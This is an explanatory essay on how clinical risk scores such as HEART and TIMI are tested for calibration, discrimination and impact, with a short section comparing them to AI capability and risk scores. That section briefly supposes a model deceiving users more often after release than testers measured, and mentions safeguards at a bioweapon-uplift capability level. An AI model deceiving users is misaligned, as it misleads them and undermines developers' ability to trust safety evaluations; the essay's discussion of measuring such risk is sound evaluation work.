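# Validating risk scores before use: what HEART, TIMI and other clinical scores show about testing AI risk and capability scores

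## What a risk score is and how one is tested

A clinical risk score is a short formula that uses a few facts about a patient to estimate how likely that patient is to suffer some harm or to already have some disease. Doctors use scores to decide whom to treat and whom to send home. Researchers produce many scores and more elaborate statistical models of the same kind, but very few reach routine use. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews that found more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19.

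A clinical risk score may work on the patients its developers studied but fail on others, and even an accurate score may not change what doctors do. Medical statisticians have developed ways to test for both problems. AI developers now also use scores to indicate how their systems will behave or what they can do, and these scores could have the same two problems.

### From chest pain to a decision

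Chest pain accounts for more than seven million visits a year to American emergency departments, according to *The HEART score has less utility with high sensitivity troponin*. *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) estimates that only about a fifth of these patients have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack, or the unstable angina that can lead to one). Doctors do not know in advance which patients have one, and sending home a patient with a heart attack can be fatal, so they keep many people for hours or days of monitoring that turns out to be unnecessary.

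Suppose a 52-year-old man comes in with chest pain and the doctor uses HEART, a risk score for such patients. HEART gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The man's history is moderately suspicious (1 point), his ECG is normal (0), he is in the middle age band (1), he has one risk factor (1) and his troponin is normal (0), so he scores 3 out of 10.

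Researchers convert points into a predicted risk using the outcomes of earlier patients. Poldervaart and colleagues pooled three studies covering 6,174 people and counted how many had a major adverse cardiac event (MACE), roughly death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen or bypass a narrowed artery, within four to six weeks. The rate was 1.6% among patients with 0 to 3 points, 12.5% among those with 4 to 6, and 49.4% among those with 7 or more. Doctors use these cut-offs to decide what to do. They reassure and discharge patients with 3 points or fewer, generally admit those with 4 to 6 for observation, and treat the rest promptly, often with an invasive procedure. The man in the example has 3 points, so he is sent home. A slightly abnormal ECG would have raised his score to 4, which is in the range for admission.

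Choosing a cut-off requires a judgement about harms that statistics alone cannot settle. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ovarian surgery. A surgeon who performs the more extensive operation whenever the risk of cancer is 10% or higher accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Likewise, a doctor who admits every chest-pain patient with a risk of 1% or more accepts up to 99 unneeded admissions to catch one event, or up to 49 if the cut-off is 2%. Emergency physicians in one survey put the tolerable rate of missed events below 1%, while an analysis by Kline and colleagues defended 2% because further testing also does harm; *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites both. The 2021 American guideline chose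 the stricter limit, according to the *Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance perspective on the 2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guidelines*. It defines low risk as a chance of death or MACE under 1% within 30 days, and calls it reasonable to send such patients home without urgent cardiac testing.

The 1.6% rate in HEART's low band would not meet that standard. But *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART) Scores* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 30-day rate of only 0.36% among 33,392 low-scoring patients at six American emergency departments, all of which used a newer, more sensitive troponin test. The same score of 3 can therefore mean different risks in different places. Doctors can also override the cut-off, and those in the study admitted 6.3% of the low-scoring patients.

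### Four measures and 1,000 invented patients

Suppose a hospital tests a score on 1,000 patients with chest pain, 100 of whom have a MACE within 30 days. The score puts each patient in one of three bands, each with a predicted risk. Doctors send patients in the low band home and keep the rest.

| Band | Patients | Patients with a MACE | Observed risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 5 | 1% | 2% |
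| Middle | 350 | 35 | 10% | 20% |
| High | 150 | 60 | 40% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 20% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the event whom the score flags. Of the 100 patients with a MACE, 95 were in the middle or high band, so sensitivity is 95%.

*Negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of patients below the cut-off who do not have the event. Here it is 495 out of 500, or 99%. NPV matters to a doctor with a low-scoring patient because she knows the score but not yet the outcome. But it depends heavily on how common the event is. Sending all 1,000 patients home regardless of score would give an NPV of 90%, and in a hospital where only one patient in 100 has a MACE, it would give 99%. A high NPV alone is therefore weak evidence for a score, and is better read alongside the sensitivity. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*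 reports on four chest-pain scores, which a computer calculated partly from patients' own answers. All four had an NPV of 0.99, but their sensitivities ranged from 91% to 97%, which means that between three and nine of every 100 patients with an event could have been sent home.

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured with the c statistic, also called the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented hospital has 100 patients with a MACE and 900 without, which makes 90,000 possible pairs. In 65,925 of them, the patient with the MACE is in the higher band. In another 18,900, both patients are in the same band, and each tie counts as half. The c statistic is therefore (65,925 + 9,450) / 90,000,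 or 0.84, which most people in the field would consider good.

*Calibration* is agreement between the predicted risk and the observed frequency, and this score is badly calibrated. It predicted 200 events (10 in the low band, 70 in the middle and 120 in the high), but only 100 happened. Each patient's predicted risk was twice the true risk for their band. This error does not affect the other three measures. Doubling every risk keeps the patients in the same order, so the c statistic stays at 0.84, and sensitivity and NPV stay the same as long as doctors go by the bands.

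Errors in the predicted percentages cause harm when people act on them. Suppose the hospital discharges patients whose predicted risk is below 1.5%. Nobody qualifies, so 500 patients with a true risk of 1% stay in the hospital. Underestimating risk is worse. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction of a cancer model by 100 would not change its c statistic, but surgeons would then advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive surgery. Dividing the invented score's predictions by 100 would lower the highest to 0.8%. The hospital would then discharge all 1,000 patients, including the 100 with a MACE, although the c statistic would still be 0.84.

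*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a milder example from scores in actual use. It compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on two million patients. QRISK2 had a c statistic of 0.771 and the NICE version of the Framingham model 0.776, so Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, but it overestimated their risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, doctors would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment using QRISK2, and 206 using Framingham. Statisticians can often correct this by recalibration, which means adjusting the predicted risks to the new setting without rebuilding the score. In the invented hospital, halving them would be enough. But a score that predicts the right number of events overall can still be poorly calibrated, because it can exaggerate the risk of the sickest patients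 and understate that of the healthiest.

### Internal validation, external validation and impact studies

Researchers build a score on a particular group of patients, the *derivation cohort*. The score nearly always looks better on that group than it will anywhere else, because some of the patterns it captures are due to chance. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data from a trial in 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly built models on samples of different sizes to predict death within 28 days from 14 variables, ten of which were noise. On the full data, the c statistic was 0.815. On small samples, when they tested each model on the same patients used to build it, the c statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average well above the true value.

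*Internal validation* corrects for this by estimating how the score would do on new patients from the same population as the derivation cohort. The simplest method is to set aside a random part of the data for testing, but Collins and colleagues advise against it in most cases because it leaves too few patients for either building or testing. They prefer bootstrapping, in which the researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. The researcher rebuilds the model on this sample and measures how much worse it does on the original data than on the sample. After several hundred repetitions, the average gap estimates the optimism, which the researcher subtracts from the first result.

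Internal validation cannot show whether a score depends on something peculiar to the place its data came from. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a deep-learning model for spotting hip fractures on X-rays. It had a c statistic of 0.78 on a random held-out part of its own dataset. This fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who were alike in age, pain and similar respects, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the make of scanner and the priority of the order. The model seems to have relied on those details, which a random split preserves in both parts of the data.

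*External validation* means testing the unchanged score on patients from a different place, time or population than the one used to build it. Moons, Altman and colleagues (2009), in *Prognosis and prognostic research*, give the example of a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. It had a sensitivity of 90% and an NPV of 97% in Canadian hospital patients, but 79% and 88% in Dutch general practice. One reason is *case mix*, the make-up of the population. General practitioners see a wider range of patients than the specialists they refer some of them to. Another reason may be the wording of one item, which requires the doctor to judge whether some other diagnosis is just as likely. A general practitioner may be less practised at this than a hospital specialist.

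A good result in an external validation applies to that setting at that time. Van Calster and colleagues call a single such study a "snapshot", and Collins and colleagues think it is misleading to call a score "validated" just because it has had one. Even many external validations can't show whether doctors act differently when they see a score's predictions, or whether patients are better off for it, because these studies only measure whether the predictions come true.

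That requires an *impact study*, which compares care with the score to care without it. Randomisation is the preferred method, and Moons and colleagues recommend randomising doctors or whole hospitals instead of patients, because a doctor who has used the score on some patients will remember it when treating patients in the comparison group. They add that the rare score with near-perfect accuracy in several validations might not need an impact study, and cite a model for acute meningitis that had a c statistic of 0.98 in two new populations.

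An experiment in Utrecht illustrates why good predictions are not enough to improve patients' outcomes. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, which the researchers had already adjusted to their own hospital. They randomised 79 anaesthesia physicians, who treated more than 12,000 patients, and showed half of these doctors each patient's predicted risk on screen during the operation. Those doctors gave more preventive drugs, but their patients had nausea and vomiting just as often as the other doctors' patients. In a second study, the screen also displayed a recommended treatment, and patients did better. This result is encouraging but less solid, because the second study compared one period with a later one, and most of its doctors had taken part in the trial and knew its results.

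The Utrecht results also show a limit of impact studies. Such studies test everything involved in using a score, including how the screen presents it and how well the treatment works, so a disappointing outcome doesn't necessarily mean the score is bad. They are also expensive. *When impact trials are not feasible*, a review of cheaper substitutes such as interviews and before-and-after comparisons, acknowledges that researchers rarely assess impact.

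### The counterparts in AI

An *AI capability score* is a number meant to indicate what an AI system can do. The most familiar example is a benchmark result, such as the share of 500 set programming problems that a model solves. Here the patient corresponds to a new task, the event is the model completing it correctly, and the decision is whether to give the model that work. An *AI risk score* is a number meant to indicate how often or how badly a system will misbehave or cause harm. Testers might run a model through 10,000 conversations and count those in which it deceives the user. In this case the patient corresponds to a conversation after release, the event is a deception, and the developer's decision is whether to release the model and how much to monitor it. If testers measure one deception in 1,000 conversations but users encounter one in 100, the score is badly calibrated, even if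 it ranks the model correctly against its rivals.

Some developers also name a capability level in advance, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. This level works like the line between 3 and 4 points on HEART. The patient corresponds to the model in its deployment setting, meaning the users, tasks, languages, tools and safeguards with which people use it. The event is a grave harm that somebody commits with the model's help, and the decision is whether to add safeguards or hold back the release. A hospital can count its MACEs after 30 days, but a developer who has set such a level hopes there will never be an event to count.

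## TIMI, 2000 to 2012: a score built on drug-trial patients and used in emergency departments

The TIMI risk score is named after Thrombolysis in Myocardial Infarction, a series of clinical trials on heart disease. Its developers published it in 2000 for patients whom doctors already believed to have an acute coronary syndrome. By 2006, emergency physicians were testing the same seven-item score on people with any kind of chest pain, most of whom did not have the syndrome.

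### Seven items from one arm of a drug trial

The TIMI 11B trial ran from 1996 to 1998 and compared two anticoagulants, standard (unfractionated) heparin and the newer enoxaparin. *The TIMI risk score for unstable angina/non-ST elevation MI* (2000) derived its score from the 1,957 patients in the heparin arm. The outcome, which occurred in 16.7% of these patients within 14 days, was death, a new or repeat heart attack, or severe recurrent ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) that required an urgent procedure.

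Washington University's *Critical Review Form*, an appraisal of the paper from an emergency-medicine department, describes how the developers chose the items. They began with twelve candidate variables and tested each one alone against the outcome. Those with a p-value below 0.20 went into a logistic regression, which estimates how much each variable raises the odds of an event while holding the others constant. The developers then removed variables until every remaining one had a p-value below 0.05. Seven survived, and a patient gets one point for each that applies:

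- age 65 or over
- at least three risk factors for coronary disease, such as diabetes or smoking
- a known narrowing of 50% or more in a coronary artery
- a shift in the ST segment, a part of the ECG trace, on arrival
- at least two episodes of angina in the past 24 hours
- aspirin use in the past seven days
- raised blood markers of heart damage

Equal weights make TIMI easy to add up, but they discard information, since a raised blood marker counts for no more than recent aspirin use. (Aspirin presumably earns a point because people who take it often have heart disease already.)

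Event rates rose steadily, from 4.7% among patients with 0 or 1 point to 40.9% among those with 6 or 7, but the c statistic was only 0.65 because few patients were at either end of the scale. About 61% of the cohort scored 3 or 4, where the event rates were 13.2% and 19.9%. A patient with an event therefore often scored the same as a patient without one, or within a point.

This was less of a problem for the score's original purpose, which was partly to choose between drugs. Event rates rose less steeply with the score in patients on enoxaparin than in those on heparin, and the American College of Cardiology's *The TIMI Risk Score for Unstable Angina/Non-ST-elevation MI* (2010) notes that enoxaparin's advantage was greatest in patients with several points, particularly four or more. Everyone in the trial was already being treated for an acute coronary syndrome, so doctors did not need the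 score to decide whom to send home.

### Three validation groups that resembled the first

The developers tested the score on three more groups: the 1,953 patients on enoxaparin in TIMI 11B, and the 1,564 on heparin and 1,607 on enoxaparin in an earlier trial, ESSENCE. Event rates rose with the score in all three groups.

The first of these groups, the enoxaparin patients in TIMI 11B, was hardly external. The trial had assigned patients to the two drugs at random, so this group differed from the derivation cohort only by chance and by treatment. Testing on it was much like testing on a held-out random half of one dataset. ESSENCE was a better test because it enrolled other patients, between 1994 and 1996, but it compared the same two drugs in the same kind of patient. Both trials required a recent episode of unstable angina or a heart attack of the relevant type, plus an ST-segment shift,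 a documented history of coronary disease or raised blood markers.

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) distinguishes reproducibility, meaning that a score works in patients very like the original ones, from transportability, meaning that it works in related but different patients. TIMI had good evidence of reproducibility but little of transportability. Independent researchers had not tested it either, although *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* recommends that they do the external validation where possible. Washington University gave the TIMI paper its lowest grade, which is for rules not yet ready for clinical use.

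The developers anticipated one problem, that in ordinary practice some patients have never had a coronary angiogram and so cannot report a known narrowing. They simulated missing information for 10%, 25% or 50% of patients, and the score predicted about as well as before. This was a useful check on missing data, but the patients in the simulation still all had an acute coronary syndrome.

### From trial patients to everyone with chest pain

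Two papers in 2006 applied TIMI to unselected emergency patients and reached different conclusions. In *Application of the TIMI risk score for unstable angina*, Pollack, Sites and colleagues (2006) scored 3,929 adults whose chest pain warranted an ECG. The rate of death, heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow within 30 days ranged from 2.1% at a score of 0 to 100% at a score of 7, and they concluded that TIMI might be useful for sorting such patients by risk. In *Prospective validation of the Thrombolysis in Myocardial Infarction Risk Score*, Chase, Robey and colleagues (2006) followed 1,458 patients and found a similar rate of 1.7% at a score of 0, but they warned doctors not to rely on TIMI alone when deciding whom to admit. Three researchers worked on both papers, and the disagreement seems to be about what the score is for. TIMI did sort patients by risk, but its lowest group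 was not safe enough to discharge.

About 59% of patients in the second study scored 0 or 1, compared with 4.3% of the trial's derivation cohort, largely because of the trial's entry rules. An ST-segment shift and raised blood markers each earn a point as well as qualifying a patient for the trial, so few trial patients could score 0. In the emergency department, 475 patients scored 0, and eight of them had an event. Discharging everyone with a score of 0 would therefore have sent home eight of the 136 patients who had events and kept 855 of the 1,322 who did not.

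A 2010 meta-analysis covered ten emergency department cohorts with 17,265 patients in total, and pooled the eight that had enough data. Of the patients who scored 0, 1.8% had a cardiac event within about 30 days. Keeping everyone who scored at least 1 gave a sensitivity of 97.2%, but only 25% of patients without an event scored 0 and could have gone home. If doctors also discharged patients who scored 1, about half of those without an event could leave, but sensitivity fell to 90.6%. The meta-analysis concluded that no cut-off should be used alone to send patients home, because each one either missed too many events or kept too many patients who didn't have one. It still found that TIMI could support a doctor's judgement, and noted that some hospitals might accept the 1.8% event rate among patients who scored 0.

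Other researchers tried to make low scores safer by adding information. Campbell, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *Combining Thrombolysis in Myocardial Infarction risk score and clear-cut alternative diagnosis*, asked doctors at a Philadelphia hospital whether each patient had an obvious non-cardiac explanation for the pain, such as acid reflux. They hoped that patients with both a low score and such an explanation would have an event rate below 1%. Among patients with a score of 0, the rate was 2.9% for the 443 with an alternative diagnosis and 2.0% for those without one. A later approach made TIMI one part of a two-hour diagnostic protocol, and an appraisal by Washington University (2018) describes a test of that protocol in nine Asia-Pacific countries.

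### How discrimination can improve while a cut-off gets worse

The table compares the Philadelphia data with those of the original trial. It combines the top scores because Campbell and colleagues did not report them separately.

| TIMI score | Share of trial patients | Event rate in trial (14 days) | Share of emergency patients | Event rate in emergency department (30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
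| 0 or 1 | 4.3% | 4.7% | 59.9% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 32.0% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 19.9% | 7.4% | 22.9% |
| 5 to 7 | 17.0% | 29.1% | 1.9% | 41.4% |

For scores up to 4, the two studies' event rates are fairly close, although the studies defined events differently and followed patients for different periods. They differed much more in how many patients had each score. The c statistic works out at about 0.74 in the emergency department, well above the trial's 0.65. But patients with 0 or 1 point accounted for 27% of all events in the emergency department, compared with about 1% in the trial.

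A change in case mix can produce both effects by itself. Suppose a cardiac ward and an emergency department each apply a three-band score to 1,000 patients, and that in both places a patient's risk is 3% in the low band, 15% in the middle band and 40% in the high band.

| Band | Risk | Ward patients | Ward events | Emergency patients | Emergency events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 100 | 3 | 600 | 18 |
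| Middle | 15% | 800 | 120 | 300 | 45 |
| High | 40% | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| All | | 1,000 | 163 | 1,000 | 103 |

On the ward, most patients are in the middle band, so 62% of the pairs used to calculate the c statistic are ties, and the statistic is only 0.62. In the emergency department, patients are more spread out across the bands, only 26% of pairs are ties, and the c statistic is 0.78. The score is equally well calibrated in both places. If doctors sent home everyone in the low band, they would miss 3 of 163 events on the ward (98% sensitivity) and 18 of 103 in the emergency department (83% sensitivity). The cut-off is therefore much more dangerous in the emergency department, even though discrimination is better there.

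Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, give a formula for the effect of spread. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ among patients with and without the event, then

c = Φ(σβ / √2)

where β is the increase in the log-odds of an event for each extra point, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard normal curve. A score therefore discriminates better if each point matters more or if patients' scores vary more. When the two groups have different standard deviations, one divides the gap between their average scores by the square root of the sum of the two squared deviations, and applies Φ to that.

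This version fits TIMI's results in the Netherlands well. In *A prospective validation of the HEART score for chest pain patients*, Backus, Six and colleagues (2013) calculated TIMI scores for 2,388 emergency patients at ten hospitals to compare with HEART. Patients with a MACE averaged 3.68 points (standard deviation 1.4), and the others averaged 2.21 (standard deviation 1.6). With a gap of 1.47 and a divisor of 2.13, the formula gives a c statistic of about 0.755, compared with the observed value of 0.75.

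TIMI scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 in the Dutch cohort and roughly 1.15 in the original trial. If each point had raised the odds equally in both, the wider spread would have lifted the c statistic from 0.65 to about 0.7. Something else must explain the rest of the increase, and the way the Dutch researchers counted events may account for part of it. Doctors diagnosed 142 of the study's 155 heart attacks when the patient first arrived. A rise in troponin is part of the definition of a heart attack, and raised cardiac markers also earn a TIMI point, so the score was partly detecting events that had already happened. Washington University had raised the same concern about the original trial.

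A score can also get worse while its c statistic stays the same. Nieboer and colleagues simulated a model in a population whose patients varied 1.5 times as much as before, while the true effect of the predictor was a third weaker. The two changes cancelled out, and the c statistic stayed at 0.92. If the predictor had kept its original strength, the c statistic would have risen to 0.96. They therefore recommend comparing the observed c statistic with the value expected in the new population if the model's predictions were all correct.

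### A harder test in Britain

The large emergency study least favourable to TIMI came from six British hospitals. In *Evaluation of Global Registry of Acute Cardiac Events*, Goodacre, Bradburn and colleagues studied 2,243 patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome. TIMI predicted major adverse events within 30 days with a c statistic of 0.682, compared with 0.656 for the patient's age alone. At 90 days the two were almost equal, at 0.693 and 0.689. They concluded that TIMI added little to the assessment of such patients.

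Case mix probably explains some of this. The researchers had excluded patients whose ECG already pointed to a diagnosis, and those with known heart disease and long or repeated attacks of typical pain. Only about 3% of the remaining patients had any ST-segment shift, so that item could do little to separate them. The researchers also excluded heart attacks already present on arrival, which removed the advantage TIMI had in the Dutch study. Age alone had one advantage over TIMI because it used each patient's exact age, while TIMI records only whether the patient has reached 65.

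The comparison is also less precise than it looks, because only 43 of the 2,243 patients had an event within 30 days. The published 95% confidence interval for TIMI, 0.662 to 0.701, treats the c statistic as a simple proportion of all the patients. A standard approximation that accounts for the 43 events gives an interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.77. The data are therefore consistent with TIMI being clearly better than age or no better at all. About a fifth of patients also lacked some of the information needed for the score. The main analysis assumed the missing items were normal, which may have made TIMI look worse.

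### What failed

TIMI's discrimination was higher in these emergency departments than in the trial that produced it, although discrimination tends to fall when scores are used in a new setting. Goodacre and colleagues cite two other emergency cohorts with a c statistic of 0.79, and Burkett, Marwick and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of risk stratification tools for emergency department patients*, found 0.71 in Australia. Estimates from small studies can vary widely, and *Evaluating the Efficacy of CPS, HEART and TIMI Score* reports 0.94 in a pilot with 102 patients.

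The predicted percentages were less consistently accurate. They were roughly right for most scores in Philadelphia, but the overall event rate in the British study was 2%, less than half the rate in the trial's lowest band. Applying the trial's figures to those patients would have greatly overestimated their risk, at least for events after the first visit.

TIMI failed most clearly when a low score was used as a reason to send someone home. The derivation cohort contained only about 84 people with 0 or 1 point, of whom about four had an event, so the trial provided very little evidence about low-scoring patients. In emergency departments, these patients made up between a third and three-fifths of everyone tested. Their event rate was 2.8% in the Dutch cohort and 3.4% in Philadelphia, lower than in the trial but still well above the 1% that many emergency physicians will accept. Discharging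 only patients with a score of 0 did not solve the problem, because in Burkett and colleagues' study that rule had a sensitivity of 97% but cleared only 13% of the patients who had no event.

The label "low risk" also depends on who else is being scored. The MSD Manuals' table *Risk of Adverse Events at 14 Days in Unstable Angina or NSTEMI* gives the event rates from the 2000 trial and classes 1 or 2 points as low risk. The rate at 2 points is 8.3%, which is low for a patient in hospital with an acute coronary syndrome but more than eight times the 1% limit for sending someone home.

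## HEART, 2008 to 2026: a score built on clinical judgement and tested in many hospitals

The Dutch cardiologist Jacob Six and two colleagues published HEART in 2008. They meant it for everyone who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, a group that doctors were already scoring with TIMI. HEART is now one of the most commonly used scores for chest pain.

### Five items and one patient

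| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| ECG | Normal | Non-specific abnormality | Significant ST-segment depression |
| Age | 45 or under | 46 to 64 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors | None | One or two | Three or more, or known arterial disease |
| Troponin | Within the normal limit | One to three times the limit | At least three times the limit |

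The risk factors include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, smoking, obesity and a family history of heart disease. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 intermediate and 7 to 10 high.

A 68-year-old woman with a normal ECG and normal troponin gets 2 points for her age and 1 because she smokes and has high blood pressure. If her doctor finds her story only slightly suspicious, her total is 3 and she can go home. If the doctor finds it moderately suspicious, her total is 4 and she stays for observation.

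Adding up points can also hide an alarming result. A 40-year-old man with an unremarkable history, a normal ECG and no risk factors scores only 2 even if his troponin is three times the normal limit. Some versions of HEART therefore count patients as low risk only if they score 3 or less and have normal troponin.

### A score without a derivation cohort

HEART's developers chose the score's items by expert opinion instead of regression (Backus, Six and colleagues, 2011, *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*). Unlike TIMI's developers, they used no dataset. Appelman and Doevendans (2022), in *Applying the HEART score is safe and saves*, attribute the score to clinical intuition and experience. The developers modelled its simple format on the Apgar score, which rates newborn babies from 0 to 10.

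Because HEART's items and weights came from clinical judgement, they cannot be overfitted, or shaped by chance patterns in a dataset. Researchers testing HEART therefore don't need to correct its measured performance for overfitting, and even the first test used patients whose data had not been used to build the score.

But the score came without any evidence that two points for age should count as much as two points for troponin. It also had no predicted risks, so researchers had to take them from the first patients they scored. Among the first 122 patients, at one hospital, 73% of those in the high band had an event, but the figure fell to 65% in a study of 880 patients and to about 50% in the larger study that followed. The c statistic also fell between those last two studies, from 0.90 to 0.83. Small samples and the retrospective scoring of patients in the two early studies may each explain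 some of the decline, but overfitting cannot.

*Prognostic factors in chest pain patients* (Backus, Six and colleagues, 2016) used regression on data from 2,388 Dutch patients to derive new weights for HEART, whose original weights came from clinical judgement. The new weights raised the c statistic only from 0.83 to 0.85, and some of that gain could be overfitting if the researchers tested the weights on the same patients they had used to derive them. The adjusted score was more useful for decisions only at risk thresholds above 25%, far higher than the 1% or 2% at which doctors consider sending someone home.

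*A Methodological Appraisal of the HEART Score and Its Variants* (2021) is much more critical. It objects that HEART omits sex and other known predictors, and that its weights do not match how strongly each item predicts events. The regression suggests that correcting the weights would have barely changed the ranking of those Dutch patients, but it does not show what effect adding new items would have had.

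### Validation in the Netherlands, Asia-Pacific and beyond

The main test of HEART was the prospective Dutch study of 2008 and 2009 in which Backus and colleagues also tested TIMI. Emergency doctors recorded each patient's details on arrival, and independent cardiologists classified the ECGs. A computer program then calculated the HEART, TIMI and GRACE scores. GRACE is a score for patients with a confirmed acute coronary syndrome. HEART had a c statistic of 0.83 for MACE within six weeks, compared with 0.75 for TIMI and 0.70 for GRACE.

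HEART put 870 of the 2,388 patients (36.4%) in its low band, and 15 of those 870 (1.7%) had a MACE. One of the 15 events was a suicide, which counted because the definition included death from any cause. The cut-off had a sensitivity of 96% and classed 43% of the patients who had no event as low risk. Discharging everyone with a TIMI score of 0 or 1 would have sent home 811 patients, slightly fewer than HEART's low band, but 23 of them had an event.

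HEART did less well in patients over 75, with a c statistic of 0.73 compared with 0.86 in younger patients. Everyone over 75 gets two points for age, so that item cannot help to distinguish between them.

*The HEART score for the assessment of patients with chest pain* (2013) repeated the comparison with data on 2,906 patients from 14 hospitals in the Asia-Pacific region. The c statistics were again 0.83 for HEART and 0.75 for TIMI. A smaller share of patients, 28.2%, scored 3 or less, and again 1.7% of them had an event. Such a close match is unusual for a score used on another continent. The test was not fully independent, because Six and Backus were among the researchers, who calculated the scores retrospectively.

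*HEART Score Risk Stratification of Low-Risk Chest Pain Patients* (2019) pooled 25 studies with 25,266 patients. In the low band, 2.1% of patients had a MACE within about six weeks, and the cut-off had a sensitivity of 96% (95% confidence interval 93% to 98%). A second set of pooled results, cited in the methodological appraisal, gave a sensitivity of 97%. The rate in the low band was only 0.7% in North American studies. The reviewers found a high risk of bias and large differences between studies, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

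Reported c statistics for HEART range from 0.61 to 0.98. The lowest comes from a study of 927 patients in Tanzania, cited by Eke Kurt, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) in *Time-stratified HEART score discrimination and calibration in emergency chest pain*. About a quarter of the patients below the cut-off in that study had an event, which the researchers attributed to limited ECG interpretation and the lack of a sensitive troponin test. *Evaluating the Efficacy of CPS, HEART and TIMI Score* reported the highest, from a small pilot in which only 26 patients had events.

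### HEART compared with doctors' own judgement

TIMI is a weak competitor to HEART, and doctors could also rely on their own impression of the patient. *Missed myocardial infarctions in ED patients prospectively categorized as low risk* (2017) compared HEART with doctors' impressions at seven American emergency departments. The researchers asked the senior doctor to rate each patient's chance of a heart attack as low, moderate or high, and calculated HEART using the higher of two troponin results. Of the 138 patients who scored 3 or less, five (3.6%) had a heart attack, so HEART missed 7% of the 69 heart attacks. None of the 118 patients whom doctors rated as low risk and who had two negative troponin tests had a heart attack.

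The comparison favoured the doctors, because patients in their low-risk group needed two negative troponin tests, while patients in HEART's low band could have a raised result if they scored few points on the other items. When the researchers used the doctors' impression without troponin, eight of 141 low-risk patients (5.7%) had a heart attack, more than with HEART. None of these differences was statistically significant, and finding no heart attacks in 118 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.9%. HEART also ranked patients better, with a c statistic of 0.87 against 0.75, although the doctors' rating had only three levels, which produces many ties.

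A later international study gave doctors a finer scale, from 0 to 100, for estimating the chance of an acute coronary syndrome. It covered 4,551 patients at 12 centres in five countries and compared the treating doctor's estimate with five scores. Doctors made their estimates 90 minutes after the patient arrived, when they had seen the ECG and the first troponin result. Their judgement, HEART, GRACE and a score from Manchester called T-MACS all had c statistics between 0.85 and 0.87, while TIMI had 0.79. Most of the doctors were still in training, so the result did not depend on long experience.

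HEART's low band was also less safe in this study. Of the 1,893 patients in it, 76 (4.0%) had a MACE within 30 days. The rate was probably high partly because 24% of all patients in the study had one.

HEART performs about as well as doctors do, which makes sense because it largely records what doctors already consider, and its first item is the doctor's own impression of the patient's story. The methodological appraisal argues that HEART is slightly worse, because its pooled sensitivity of 96% to 97% is below the 98% that doctors achieve without it. That comparison uses different groups of patients, so it is weaker evidence than a study that measures both in the same patients.

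### What a better troponin test did to the score

High-sensitivity troponin tests detect concentrations 10 to 100 times lower than older tests. HEART assigns troponin points relative to the test's normal limit, so some patients may score differently after a hospital switches tests, even though the item's wording stays the same. The outcome also changes, because doctors using the new test diagnose unstable angina less often. The test reveals heart-muscle damage in some patients who would once have received that diagnosis.

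*The HEART score has less utility with high sensitivity troponin*, published in July 2026, examined 1,014 patients who came to a Kentucky hospital in the second half of 2021. The table compares its c statistics with those from the Dutch study, in which no hospital used the high sensitivity troponin test.

| Information used | Dutch study, older tests | Kentucky study, high-sensitivity test |
|---|---|---|
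| Troponin only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Troponin and ECG | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| All five HEART items | 0.83 | 0.88 |

HEART discriminated at least as well in Kentucky as in the Netherlands. But history, age and risk factors, which had added 0.05 to the c statistic in the Dutch study, added nothing in Kentucky. Weighting all items equally also looks harder to justify with the new troponin test. In Kentucky, a troponin result in the top category multiplied the odds of an event by about 71. Each HEART point multiplied them by 2.2 on average, so two points from other items would typically multiply the odds by less than five.

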